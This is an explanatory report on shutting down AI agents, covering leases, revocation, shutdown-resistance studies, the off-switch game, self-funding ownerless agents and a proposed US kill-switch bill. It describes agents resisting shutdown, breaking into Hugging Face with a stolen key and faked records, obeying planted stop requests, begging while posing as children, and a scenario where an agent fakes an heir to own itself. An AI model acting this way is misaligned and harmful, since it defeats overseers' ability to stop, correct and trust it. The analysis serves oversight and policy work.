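Revoking credentials works best when they form a chain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. The agents don't have to cooperate. But the chain includes only credentials issued through it, so it would not include the ones that OpenAI's agents made for themselves with a stolen signing key.

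The services an agent uses also have to check whether its permission is still valid. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit, and the seller may hold the company to the deal. A check before each important action would have prevented this.

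Cutting the network can be very fast. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, Nvidia says its reference hardware design for agent safety can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its boundary. However, a disconnected machine can't receive a stop command, and splitting a network can make matters worse. At PARC, if someone unplugged the link between two halves of a worm, each half treated the other as lost and replaced it, so there were two worms when the link came back. Isolating each affected machine is safer than splitting the network between them.

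A spending limit can catch an agent that appears to be working normally. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, repeats a second-hand story about four research agents that ran for eleven days while two of them passed messages back and forth in a loop. Every health check was normal, and nobody noticed the loop until a $47,000 bill arrived. If the story's figures are right and the agents spent at a steady rate, a $1,000 limit would have stopped them in under six hours.

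### Asking the agent to stop

An operator can also send the agent a message telling it to stop. This gives the agent a chance to save its work and report what it was doing, but the model may not act on the message.

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026), some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials. However, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that most results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. In 63,000 newer tests reported in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), seven models failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of stop requests, depending on the setting, and no model complied every time.

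An agent may also obey the wrong person. Biyani and colleagues planted unauthorised stop requests in files and search results that agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the 32 requests, and Fable 5 obeyed one. *The Law of Stop* recounts a more serious case from *Agents of Chaos*, in which a stranger changed their display name to match the owner's. On the stranger's instructions, the agent deleted its files, handed over its administrator rights and shut itself down.

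A digital signature helps with both problems. When agents could check that a stop request came from a trusted operator, the rate at which Fable 5 failed to stop fell from 23% to zero on one set of tasks. Some other models kept going even after confirming that the request was genuine, so the operator also needs a way to stop the agent from outside. The controlling program is ordinary software, and an operator can cut off its accounts and connections whatever the model outputs.

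### Sub-agents, time limits and caps

Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown to avoid orphaned sub-agents. In this approach, a parent agent passes the stop signal to its sub-agents, which pass it on to any of their own. But if a parent crashes, it won't send the signal, and its sub-agents will keep working.

Reid and colleagues therefore recommend a limit on how long each agent can run. But a time limit on each agent may not limit how long the group runs. One of the PARC worms had a timer that ended each segment after a random interval, and the worm survived because other segments replaced the lost ones. Similarly, an agent with a 24-hour limit could start a sub-agent in its last hour, and the sub-agent could do the same the next day. To prevent this, the platform should give each sub-agent a deadline no later than its parent's.

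Limiting how many sub-agents each agent may start has a similar weakness. If the limit is five, the first agent can start five, those can start 25, and those can start 125. That makes 156 agents, none of which has broken its own limit. A cap of 20 on the total number of agents would stop the growth partway through the second generation.

Reid and colleagues propose that the platform cap how many sub-agents run at once, how often they call other services, and how many resources they use. These caps limit the damage but don't end it, since 20 leftover agents can still do a lot of harm. The caps also apply only on platforms that enforce them, so they wouldn't restrict an agent that had copied itself to computers elsewhere.

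### Shutting down everything in the right order

Residue includes scheduled jobs and saved instructions as well as sub-agents. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes coordinated shutdown, a method for stopping an agent and dealing with all its residue together. Lu wrote it for tests of AI systems, but most of it would also suit agents in everyday use.

The method relies on records, which the agents can't alter, of everything each agent starts or delegates and the permissions involved. The platform could write an entry whenever it carries out an agent's request. A shutdown would go roughly as follows:

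1. The shutdown program looks up everything the agent has started.
2. If people depend on a service the agent provides, a trusted replacement takes it over.
3. The program disables any job that is set to start when the agent goes silent.
4. It stops the agent, cancels its running and pending work, and revokes its access.
5. It disables saved instructions and settings that could restart the work.
6. A separate program checks for anything still running, scheduled or able to log in.

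The third step is easy to miss. Some programs wait for a regular signal and start a task when it doesn't arrive. Companies use them, for example, to start a backup server when the main one fails. The invoice agent might have a monitor that launches a new copy whenever the nightly run doesn't happen. If an administrator stopped the agent without disabling the monitor, the monitor would launch a new copy the next night.

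In an emergency, there may be no time to go through the list before stopping the agent. Lu says the final check should follow an urgent stop, not delay it. The job that starts when the agent goes silent is harder to handle, because stopping the agent sets it off. An operator could immediately block the agent's outside actions but keep its process and regular signal running until someone disables the job.

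When records are incomplete, the operator has to choose between leaving some of the agent's work running and stopping work that isn't the agent's. If the shutdown program can't tell which of a server's 50 jobs belong to the agent, the operator may have to stop all 50. Coordinated shutdown also can't undo what an agent has already done outside the operator's systems, as OpenAI found in July.

### Leases

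All these methods depend on someone deciding to stop the agent, and people often don't. *The Law of Stop* describes a February 2026 accident at a station near Boston, where a man fell on an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The article also analyses 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, which two language models had classified, and finds that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them.

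A lease is permission to run that lapses at a set time unless someone renews it, so the agent stops if nobody does anything. Similarly, a mine built to the 120-day standard stops working when its battery runs out. With a simple kill switch, the agent usually keeps running unless someone acts. In Hemingway's first example, the agent checks for a stop flag before each step and continues if it finds none, though the post recommends that real systems stop when they can't read the flag.

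Suppose a supervising program renews an agent's 15-minute lease every five minutes, then crashes. The agent also uses access tokens, which let it use a service without logging in again. Each token lasts 60 minutes, and the agent can get a new one at any time during its lease.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The supervisor renews the lease until 12:15, then crashes |
| 12:05 | The next renewal does not arrive |
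| Just before 12:15 | The agent obtains a new 60-minute token |
| 12:15 | The lease lapses and the agent stops |
| Just before 13:15 | The token expires |

The agent stops within 15 minutes of losing its supervisor, but its token can stay usable for up to 75 minutes, which is the 15-minute lease plus the token's 60-minute lifetime. During the last hour, a script that the agent left running or anyone who had stolen the token could still use it.

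The simplest fix is to make every token expire no later than the lease. A token issued at 12:14 would then last one minute. The service could instead check the lease each time someone uses the token, but this would add traffic and make the service depend on the lease system. Five-minute tokens would cut the maximum from 75 minutes to 20 without any link to the lease.

A short lease also causes more accidental stops. The agent in this example will survive any supervisor outage shorter than ten minutes but none longer than 15. If one supervisor renews the leases of a thousand agents, a 20-minute fault stops them all. Reid and colleagues make a similar point about decentralised identity systems, whose short-lived credentials need frequent replacement and so suit long-running agents badly. Researchers are working on ways to tie credentials to a regular signal. One proposal, for groups of agents,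 is Deochake's *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, cited in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026).

A 15-minute lease would not have stopped the invoice agent, because the supervisor is a program and would have kept renewing the lease long after the employee left. A lease is evidence of human supervision only if a person has to renew it. Nobody will do that every 15 minutes, so an agent could be required to hold two current leases to keep running. The supervisor program would renew the short one, which would expire and stop the agent if the supervisor failed. The other would last perhaps 90 days, and only a named person could renew it.

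### When people depend on the agent

Suppose a hospital agent monitors patients' sensors and alerts a nurse when a reading looks wrong. If its lease lapses overnight, the nurses may take the silence to mean that every patient is well, so stopping the agent could be more dangerous than leaving it unsupervised for another hour.

European law requires high-risk AI systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but *The Law of Stop* points out that such rules rarely explain what counts as safe. For the hospital, a safe state might mean that the sensors sound their own alarms at the nurses' station. This would produce more false alarms, but no patient would go unwatched. On a power grid, an agent that sets generator output could leave the generators at their last settings for a few minutes, but not for hours, because demand changes. A simpler automatic control or a human operator would then have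 to take over.

An operator can also stop an agent only partly. For example, the operator could take away the grid agent's power to change settings but let it keep reporting faults. This removes most of the danger from an unsupervised agent and keeps much of its value.

These fallbacks need people who can still do the work. Reid and colleagues warn that staff who oversee automated systems may lose the skills the job requires, and suggest leaving some decisions to people. A hospital could go further and switch the agent off for an hour each month, when staff are ready for it. This would take some time but would show whether the fallback works.

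An agent that its deployer may consider too important to stop can also do a great deal of harm if its instructions are out of date or someone else takes control of it. The deployer should therefore build and test a fallback before anyone comes to rely on the agent. An accidental stop will then cause some extra work rather than an emergency, so the deployer can keep the lease short instead of being tempted to make it very long.

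OpenAI can halt a research job in 35 seconds with little risk to the public, but a cloud host that finds an unfamiliar agent on its servers can't assume that stopping it is as safe. The host may not know, for example, that a hospital depends on the agent. If the agent is doing no visible harm, the host should try to reach the customer before switching it off. Deployers could help by giving the host an emergency contact and instructions for a safe shutdown in advance.

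### The off-switch game

Under a lease, an agent stops when its supervisor goes silent, but an agent that decided for itself might take the silence as a reason to continue. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyzes when an agent would have a reason to let a person switch it off.

The model has a robot and a human. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

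Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which value is correct, but the robot doesn't.

| Choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting, because the human prevents a loss of 10 in 40% of cases. In general, the advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is

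Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action, π(U) is the probability that the human allows it, and E means the average. If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, Δ is never negative, so the robot has no reason to disable its off switch.

That result depends on the robot being uncertain and the human being competent. If the robot is certain that an action is good, the human can tell it nothing useful, and any chance of a mistaken "no" makes waiting worse than acting. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, deferring in the example is worth 6 − 10e, which is less than 2 when e is above 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic version in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch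 problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, with an imperfectly rational human, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain what the human wants.

The original paper's model can be extended to owners who have disappeared, a case the paper does not discuss. Suppose the owner replies with probability p, a reply is always correct, and the agent does nothing if no reply comes. Deferring is then worth 6p, while acting is still worth 2, so the agent does better to act whenever p is below one third. If p is 0.1, for example, deferring is worth only 0.6.

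A more confident agent would act even when a reply is likely. If the action is good with probability 0.9, acting is worth 8 and deferring is worth 9p, where p is the probability of a reply, so acting is better unless p is above about 0.89. If the action is as likely to be bad as good, acting is worth nothing on average, and even a small chance of a reply makes deferring better.

These figures rest on the strong assumptions that the agent has a good estimate of p, waiting has no downside, there is only one decision, and the human is the agent's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself. Today's agents are not built to calculate values this way, so the one-third threshold does not predict their behavior, but it does show that an agent designed to defer to its owner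 can lose its reason to defer when the owner leaves.

A backup owner makes a reply more likely. If two people each have an independent one-in-four chance of replying, the chance of at least one reply is about 44%. Deferring is then worth about 2.6, which makes it better than acting. With only one person, it would be worth 1.5.

A gate outside the agent that blocks important actions until someone approves them is safer than leaving the choice to the agent, because an action stays blocked if nobody replies. In the example, when the owner never replies, the owner misses an average gain of 2 for each blocked action. But the model includes only the action's value to the owner. If the action also makes the host worse off by 3, the owner and host together lose an average of 1 when the agent acts, and an agent that considered only its owner's gain would still act.

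## Agents with no owner that pay for their own running

A lease or an outside gate works only if someone sets it up before the agent's owner disappears. If nobody does, unpaid bills will usually stop the agent eventually. But an agent that could earn money and pay its own bills might keep running indefinitely.

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the term "self-sovereign agent" for an AI system that can get and spend the resources it needs to keep running without human involvement. They acknowledge that no complete example exists yet. But agents have already done parts of this, mostly with the help of blockchains.

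### Wallets, rented computers and sealed hardware

A blockchain is a shared record of who holds what, kept in copies on many independent computers. Anyone can open an account on it, called a wallet, by generating a private key, which is a long secret number. Whoever has the key can spend the money in the wallet. A bank would ask for proof of identity, but these computers check only the digital signature made with the key, so software can control a wallet as easily as a person can.

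An agent can use this money to buy computing. Some companies accept cryptocurrency for access to AI models, and online markets let people rent out spare machines to anyone who pays. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain, match jobs to machines and pay the machines' owners automatically. The AI model runs on those ordinary machines, not on the blockchain.

Normally, whoever launches an agent could keep a copy of its key and take the money. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer's processor, prevents this. Even the computer's owner can't read or change what runs inside, and the agent generates its key there and never sends it out. The chip can also sign a statement of which program it is running, so outsiders can check that nobody has altered the program.

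Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes how a team used this method to give an agent sole control of an account on X, the social network:

1. The developers gave the sealed program the passwords to an email account and an X account.
2. The program checked that the email account had no recovery options and changed its password to one that only the program knew.
3. It changed the X password too, linked the account to that email address, removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all other sessions.

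The seal protected the agent's secrets, so the developers could no longer post as the agent or reset its password. But they had programmed it to give the passwords back after seven days. They could still shut it down by unplugging the one machine it ran on, and the agent also depended on an outside company for its model.

### What happened to Spore.fun's agents

Spore.fun is the best-documented attempt to make agents support themselves. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, a market for sealed computing, launched it in December 2024. Each agent issued a meme coin, a cryptocurrency whose price depends mainly on how much attention it attracts, and was supposed to pay for its computing from the proceeds. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If the coin didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days,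 the agent was programmed to destroy itself.

In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied four months of posts and blockchain records and interviewed two of the developers. They counted 13 offspring across four successive generations of two, six, four and one. By May 2025, only the original agent was still running. Its coin had a market value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072.

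This money came from people speculating on the coins, not from customers paying for work. Automated traders called snipers watched the wallets that funded new launches and bought up each new coin before ordinary buyers could, which wiped out an early generation of agents. The developers had to change the launch procedure twice to protect later generations, so the agents were not really supporting themselves.

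The agents also changed in unplanned ways. Two of them, Adam and Eve, started with identical code but had different conversations on X. Within weeks Adam was rejecting human involvement in the design of its offspring, while Eve welcomed it. Hostile users found they could make an agent repeat an insult by posting it many times, because the agent stored what people said to it. An owner's original instructions may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent behaves years later.

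Accounts conflict on whether anyone could stop these agents. The 2025 study says the developers had a kill switch that could end any agent at will. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) says that even the developers could not terminate an agent after launch, and *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) says no human could. The 2025 study drew on interviews with the developers, so it deserves more weight unless they later removed the switch. Either way, X could have suspended the accounts that the agents needed to attract buyers.

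### Whether an agent can earn enough

Qu and colleagues say an agent can support itself when its expected income at least covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's income over a given period. Its costs are model use, outside tools, computing and storage, cryptocurrency transaction fees, and work it has to repeat after failures.

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OpenLife*, a study of about twelve weeks with six agents that had budgets but no assigned task. They called running out of money "death", but they also opened accounts for the agents and repaired failures, because online services are not set up for agents to do everything alone. One agent, sami, at first woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep.

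*79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife), a blog post in the name of the agent sami, reports a budget of $30 a day and a single paid job, building a bot for a client. The agent would have had to earn about 47 times as much to cover its costs. One publishing site banned it, another suspended it, and a job market for agents rejected all its bids. The blog also asks readers for money, which gives whoever writes it a reason to make the agent's position sound desperate.

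Other agents have earned more, at least briefly. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. That is almost $29 a day, nearly enough to cover sami's budget, but sites that ban mass posting would soon cut off this income. They also cite a 2025 benchmark in which agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects, though newer models could probably earn more.

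Begging takes less skill. Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* that agents are asking people for $20 and saying they will be shut down without it, sometimes while pretending to be children.

Sceptics think an ownerless agent would soon run out of money or access because it depends on so many services. Suppose it needs five, and each has a 5% chance of cutting it off in any month. The chance that it still has all five after a year is about 5%. If it can replace a lost service nine times out of ten, that chance rises to about 74%. The argument therefore depends heavily on how easily an agent can replace lost services, which Sami could seldom do.

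Qu and colleagues reply that an agent needs to be profitable only in one narrow line of work, or only some of the time, and that costs are falling. A lucky agent could also run on its savings. If the original Spore.fun agent's $114,072 held its value, that money would cover sami's budget for more than ten years. The sceptics are probably right about most agents today, but a single well-funded agent could still be a problem for a long time.

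### Whether an agent can copy itself

An agent tied to one machine stops when that machine does, even if it has plenty of money. To keep running, it would have to launch working copies faster than people removed them, which Qu and colleagues write as λ_spawn > λ_takedown. If hosts removed two copies a week and the agent launched only one, it would eventually disappear.

The evidence that AI models can copy themselves is mixed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review published in October, assessed two studies from 2025. One offered weak evidence that they can, but did not test the whole process. The other tested separate parts of the process and found that models fell short. Neither showed an agent continuing to copy itself without human help while also having to obtain computing power and avoid detection.

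*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes a test that combined breaking into computers with copying a model. According to the paper, earlier research had tested these separately. The copy included everything needed to run the model. Outside a test, an agent would still have to keep its copies running. The owner of a hacked computer may notice the copy, and a rented computer costs money every month.

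An agent that can copy itself won't necessarily try to. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* notes that the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident did not copy their weights or look for replacement computing resources, but it still predicts that agents no human can unplug will eventually exist. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that shutting down such an agent could be extraordinarily difficult if it was also capable of catastrophic harm, but says that others might spread widely and do little damage.

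### An heir for every agent

Hu and Fangting imagine a rule that would keep agents from becoming ownerless. Their *Agent Inheritance Protocol* presents it as a fictional standard, ERC-42424, on a website that imitates the Ethereum blockchain's registry of standards. Nobody has deployed it.

They compare ownerless agents with feral animals, which descend from domesticated ones but live outside human control. Feral animals do harm because they are good at surviving, not because they are defective. Free-ranging cats, for example, kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States. An ownerless trading agent might likewise keep doing exactly what its owner built it to do, long after anyone wanted it to.

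The law holds owners responsible for their domesticated animals. Because nobody is responsible for feral ones, it also forbids people to abandon animals. The imaginary standard would do the same for agents by requiring each one to have a designated heir and either a human owner or a community that governs it. After a registry recorded the owner's death, the heir would have a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir didn't, verified humans would vote on a new owner. If too few voted, the agent would become common property.

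Hu and Fangting then looked for weaknesses in their own proposal, using language models to help play both attacker and defender. An attacker could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take over the owner's agents. Someone who held a dead owner's keys could suppress the record of the death and keep collecting the agents' earnings. Worst of all, an automatic transfer on death would give an heir a reason to have the owner killed.

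They responded by requiring several independent witnesses, a period in which the owner could prove they were alive, and a delay before any transfer. But stronger identity checks also make a false identity more valuable. In the final attack, the agent buys identity credentials, hires people to pass biometric checks for it and names a fake human as the heir to its ownership. When the real owner dies, ownership passes to the fake heir, which leaves the agent in control of itself. The registry then shows a verified owner who does not exist.

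That attack needs a capable and dishonest agent, but the proposal also has simpler weaknesses. Hu and Fangting acknowledge that compliance would be voluntary, so someone who wanted an ownerless agent could ignore the standard. They also leave open whether an heir could refuse, as many would want to if the agent was losing money or had harmed someone. Naming an heir would be most useful for careful owners whose agents are worth inheriting.

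The comparison with animals also makes ownerless agents seem harder to stop than they are. Hu and Fangting say that authorities can kill feral pigs as a last resort but have no equivalent on an unalterable blockchain. This is largely true of smart contracts, but an AI agent's model runs on a computer that someone can switch off.

### Reversing one contract in 2016

Even a smart contract is not completely beyond outside control, as Ethereum's users showed in 2016. The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract, held about a seventh of all ether, Ethereum's currency. That June an attacker used a flaw in its code to move about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million, into a separate contract. No company or court could cancel the transfer, but the fund's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks.

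Ethereum's developers used the time to write new software that moved the money into a contract from which investors could claim refunds. Most of the network adopted it in July. This was a hard fork, a change that makes the old and new versions of the software keep different records. Some users objected to rewriting the outcome of a contract and kept running the old version as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

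Reversing one theft on Ethereum took about a month and the agreement of most of the network, and it split the community. Its users are unlikely to go through that again for an agent with $114,072. Even if a fork took an agent's money, the computer it runs on might still be running.

### Refusing to serve an agent

It is easier to cut off the services the agent uses. Hu and Fangting describe this as "quarantine rather than culling".

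| Who can refuse | What the agent loses | How it might get round this |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's next decision | Use another provider or downloaded weights |
| Computing host | The machine it runs on | Move to another host, if it has a copy of its files and keys elsewhere |
| Stablecoin issuer | Use of that issuer's coins | Hold a currency with no issuer, such as bitcoin |
| Cryptocurrency exchange | A way to trade its coins for other money | Use another exchange, or pay in cryptocurrency |
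| Website or social network | Customers, buyers or an audience | Open a new account or use another site |

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer tries to keep its value fixed, usually at one dollar. Many issuers can freeze the coins in a particular wallet without the wallet's key. Some can also cancel frozen coins and issue replacements, so a court might be able to use an ownerless agent's stablecoins to pay for the cleanup. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law should let authorities freeze or seize an agent's funds but also keep people liable if they helped deploy the agent or profited from it. Otherwise people could use ownerless agents to avoid responsibility.

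Companies already refuse agents for commercial reasons. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon and JPMorgan are blocking agents that can pay in stablecoins. Such blocks need no new law, but they can also shut out agents that have responsible owners.

Getting every important service to act is harder. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong argue that each company has a reason to treat the agent as someone else's problem. An internet provider doesn't inspect what its customers run, and someone who rents out a sealed machine can't see what is inside, though they can still switch it off. The main difficulty is working out which machine to switch off. The agent's payments may help, because most blockchains show publicly where a wallet sends money.

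Computing markets could also screen agents before they start. A sealed chip can prove which program it is running, so a market could accept only programs that stop after a set time or hand control back to a named person, as the X agent did after seven days. Someone who wanted an unstoppable agent could still look for a market without that rule, but would have fewer places to run it.

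## Shutdown and recall duties in AI law

Companies that refuse to serve an ownerless agent mostly do so by choice. A law could require them to act, but the closest laws and bills mainly cover companies that sell AI, and many leftover agents belong to customers.

The main US proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

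### Which companies the bill covers

The bill applies to a company that operates a powerful AI system, or a product containing one, and offers it to others over the internet. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A system counts as powerful if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices.

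If cloud prices fell, the bill could stop covering a system that was as capable as before. For example, if a developer used $150 million worth of computing to train a model and prices then fell by 40%, the same computing would cost $90 million, and the bill would no longer cover the model. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could fix this problem then.

The revenue test could also exempt new models, because the bill's wording allows "such technology" to mean either one particular model or AI in general. Under the first reading, a model released in March 2027 could not be covered before January 2028, however much it earned, because it had no revenue in 2026. The second reading would close this gap. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* follows the second reading, describing the test as $500 million a year from AI in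 general.

A software company that sells an assistant built on someone else's model could be covered if it earned enough from the assistant. The company with the forgotten invoice agent would not be covered, because it uses the agent only for its own accounts.

### What those companies would have to do

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the rules would have to require each company to be able to:

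- stop inference, which means running the model to produce output
- end users' access
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers a risk
- shut the technology down

The power to suspend a "use pattern" could be useful against leftover agents. A developer might look for accounts whose API keys have called its model every night for a year without anyone logging in, then suspend them if its terms of service required customers to supervise their agents. But the bill only requires the developer to be able to suspend such accounts, not to look for them.

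A company would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
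- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the rule on deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm, so an AI office assistant that deleted one file and hid the deletion from its monitor would arguably qualify. The Next Web nevertheless calls the bar high, "at least on paper".

After an incident, the Secretary could order the company to take proportionate action, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill's text, however, the Secretary can give the order only after an incident has occurred, and the incident need not be catastrophic.

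A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or a forensic review. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue.

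Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. For a company that only just met the revenue test, 25 days of fines at the higher rate would equal a year's revenue from the technology.

Another clause could make the fines much weaker. If a "technical defect" leads to a violation, it doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose kill switch failed in an emergency might have a month to repair it, during which fines could otherwise have reached $600 million. A court might read the clause more narrowly, but excluding emergency orders from it would be safer.

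### Whether the July agents would have counted

The sponsors cite the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the bill. But the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

This may explain why the bill fits the case so badly. It covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes this problem and adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while the break-in involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

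Red-teaming means attacking a system, or pushing it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses. The bill's definition requires "a controlled environment", which Hugging Face's production machines clearly were not. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing a fine of $2 million a day would certainly argue that the break-in happened during such testing. The agents were still working on their test exercises when they broke in, and OpenAI said that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation".

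The better reading is that a test covers only the systems the tester controls. Otherwise an AI company's agents could break into anyone's computers during a test without causing a covered incident. A court might disagree, so Congress should write that limit into the bill. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, has a narrower exclusion. It requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, unless the deception happened in an evaluation designed to produce it. That exclusion would not cover deception during a test of hacking skill, because such a test is not designed to make a model deceive the staff running it.

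Models from Anthropic and Meta have also hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Lieu cites such incidents as a reason to pass the bill quickly, but the exclusion might mean that the bill covers none of them.

It is also unclear whether the bill covers the unreleased model, which nearly all the agents ran on. On a strict reading, the bill covers OpenAI only for technology it offers to others. On a looser reading, OpenAI qualifies through its public products and then owes the same duties for any "covered technology of such covered entity", including research models that cost enough to train. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was public but may have been too new to pass a strict revenue test.

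If the incident did count, perhaps because the agents had faked records of what they were doing, OpenAI would have had fifteen days to report it. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July, so the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. If its staff had treated the alert of 27 June as a covered incident, the report would have been due on 12 July, when the attack on Hugging Face was already in its third day. Fifteen days is too long for incidents that develop this quickly.

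OpenAI already had all four abilities the bill would require but was slow to use them. The bill also contains no duty to monitor, and a company that watched its agents less closely would learn of fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

### What a shutdown order would leave running

The bill does not define "shut down". The abilities it lists all concern running a model or giving people access to it. No clause expressly requires a company to find copies of a model, remove residue or trace agents that its customers run.

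An emergency order might go further, because the action it requires "may include" the listed abilities and so could presumably include others. The Secretary could perhaps have ordered OpenAI to cancel the signing key its agents had stolen. But an order binds only the company the bill covers, so it could not make a customer delete a script an agent had written or a storage company close an account an agent had opened.

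CISA would also have 180 days to publish standards for shutting down AI systems. The standards could include a checklist for scheduled jobs, credentials and sub-agents, but they would be voluntary.

The company would have to notify operators and users of its technology about an order, but not the owners of computers that the system had broken into. Those owners could not easily find out from the government either, because the bill exempts companies' nonpublic reports from freedom-of-information laws. Keeping security flaws secret makes sense, but the bill could require the company to privately tell the owner of each affected computer.

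Customers who received a notice would have no duty to act, and a temporary shutdown would not retire their forgotten agents. If the developer of the invoice agent's model suspended service for three weeks, the agent would fail every night and then start working again when service returned. A developer could find forgotten agents during such an interruption by asking customers to confirm each key before it restored access.

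The bill would preserve a dangerous model, which investigators may need as evidence. A proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further with the most dangerous systems. His office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes a new federal agency that would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any artificial superintelligence.

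### The bill's chances before January

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a page on a legislation-tracking site, lists 12 cosponsors as of October, two of them Republicans. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Lieu wants Congress to pass it before then. Broadband Breakfast reports that House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November, and they will control the House in January. So a new version next year seems more likely than passage in the next four weeks, and it would let the sponsors rewrite the testing exclusion.

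In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

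Paul's concern about scope applies less to the House bill, whose thresholds would exclude almost all medical software companies. But the party's reluctance may be harder to overcome. Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite in my caucus" to regulate AI, in an article that WFMD republished as *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

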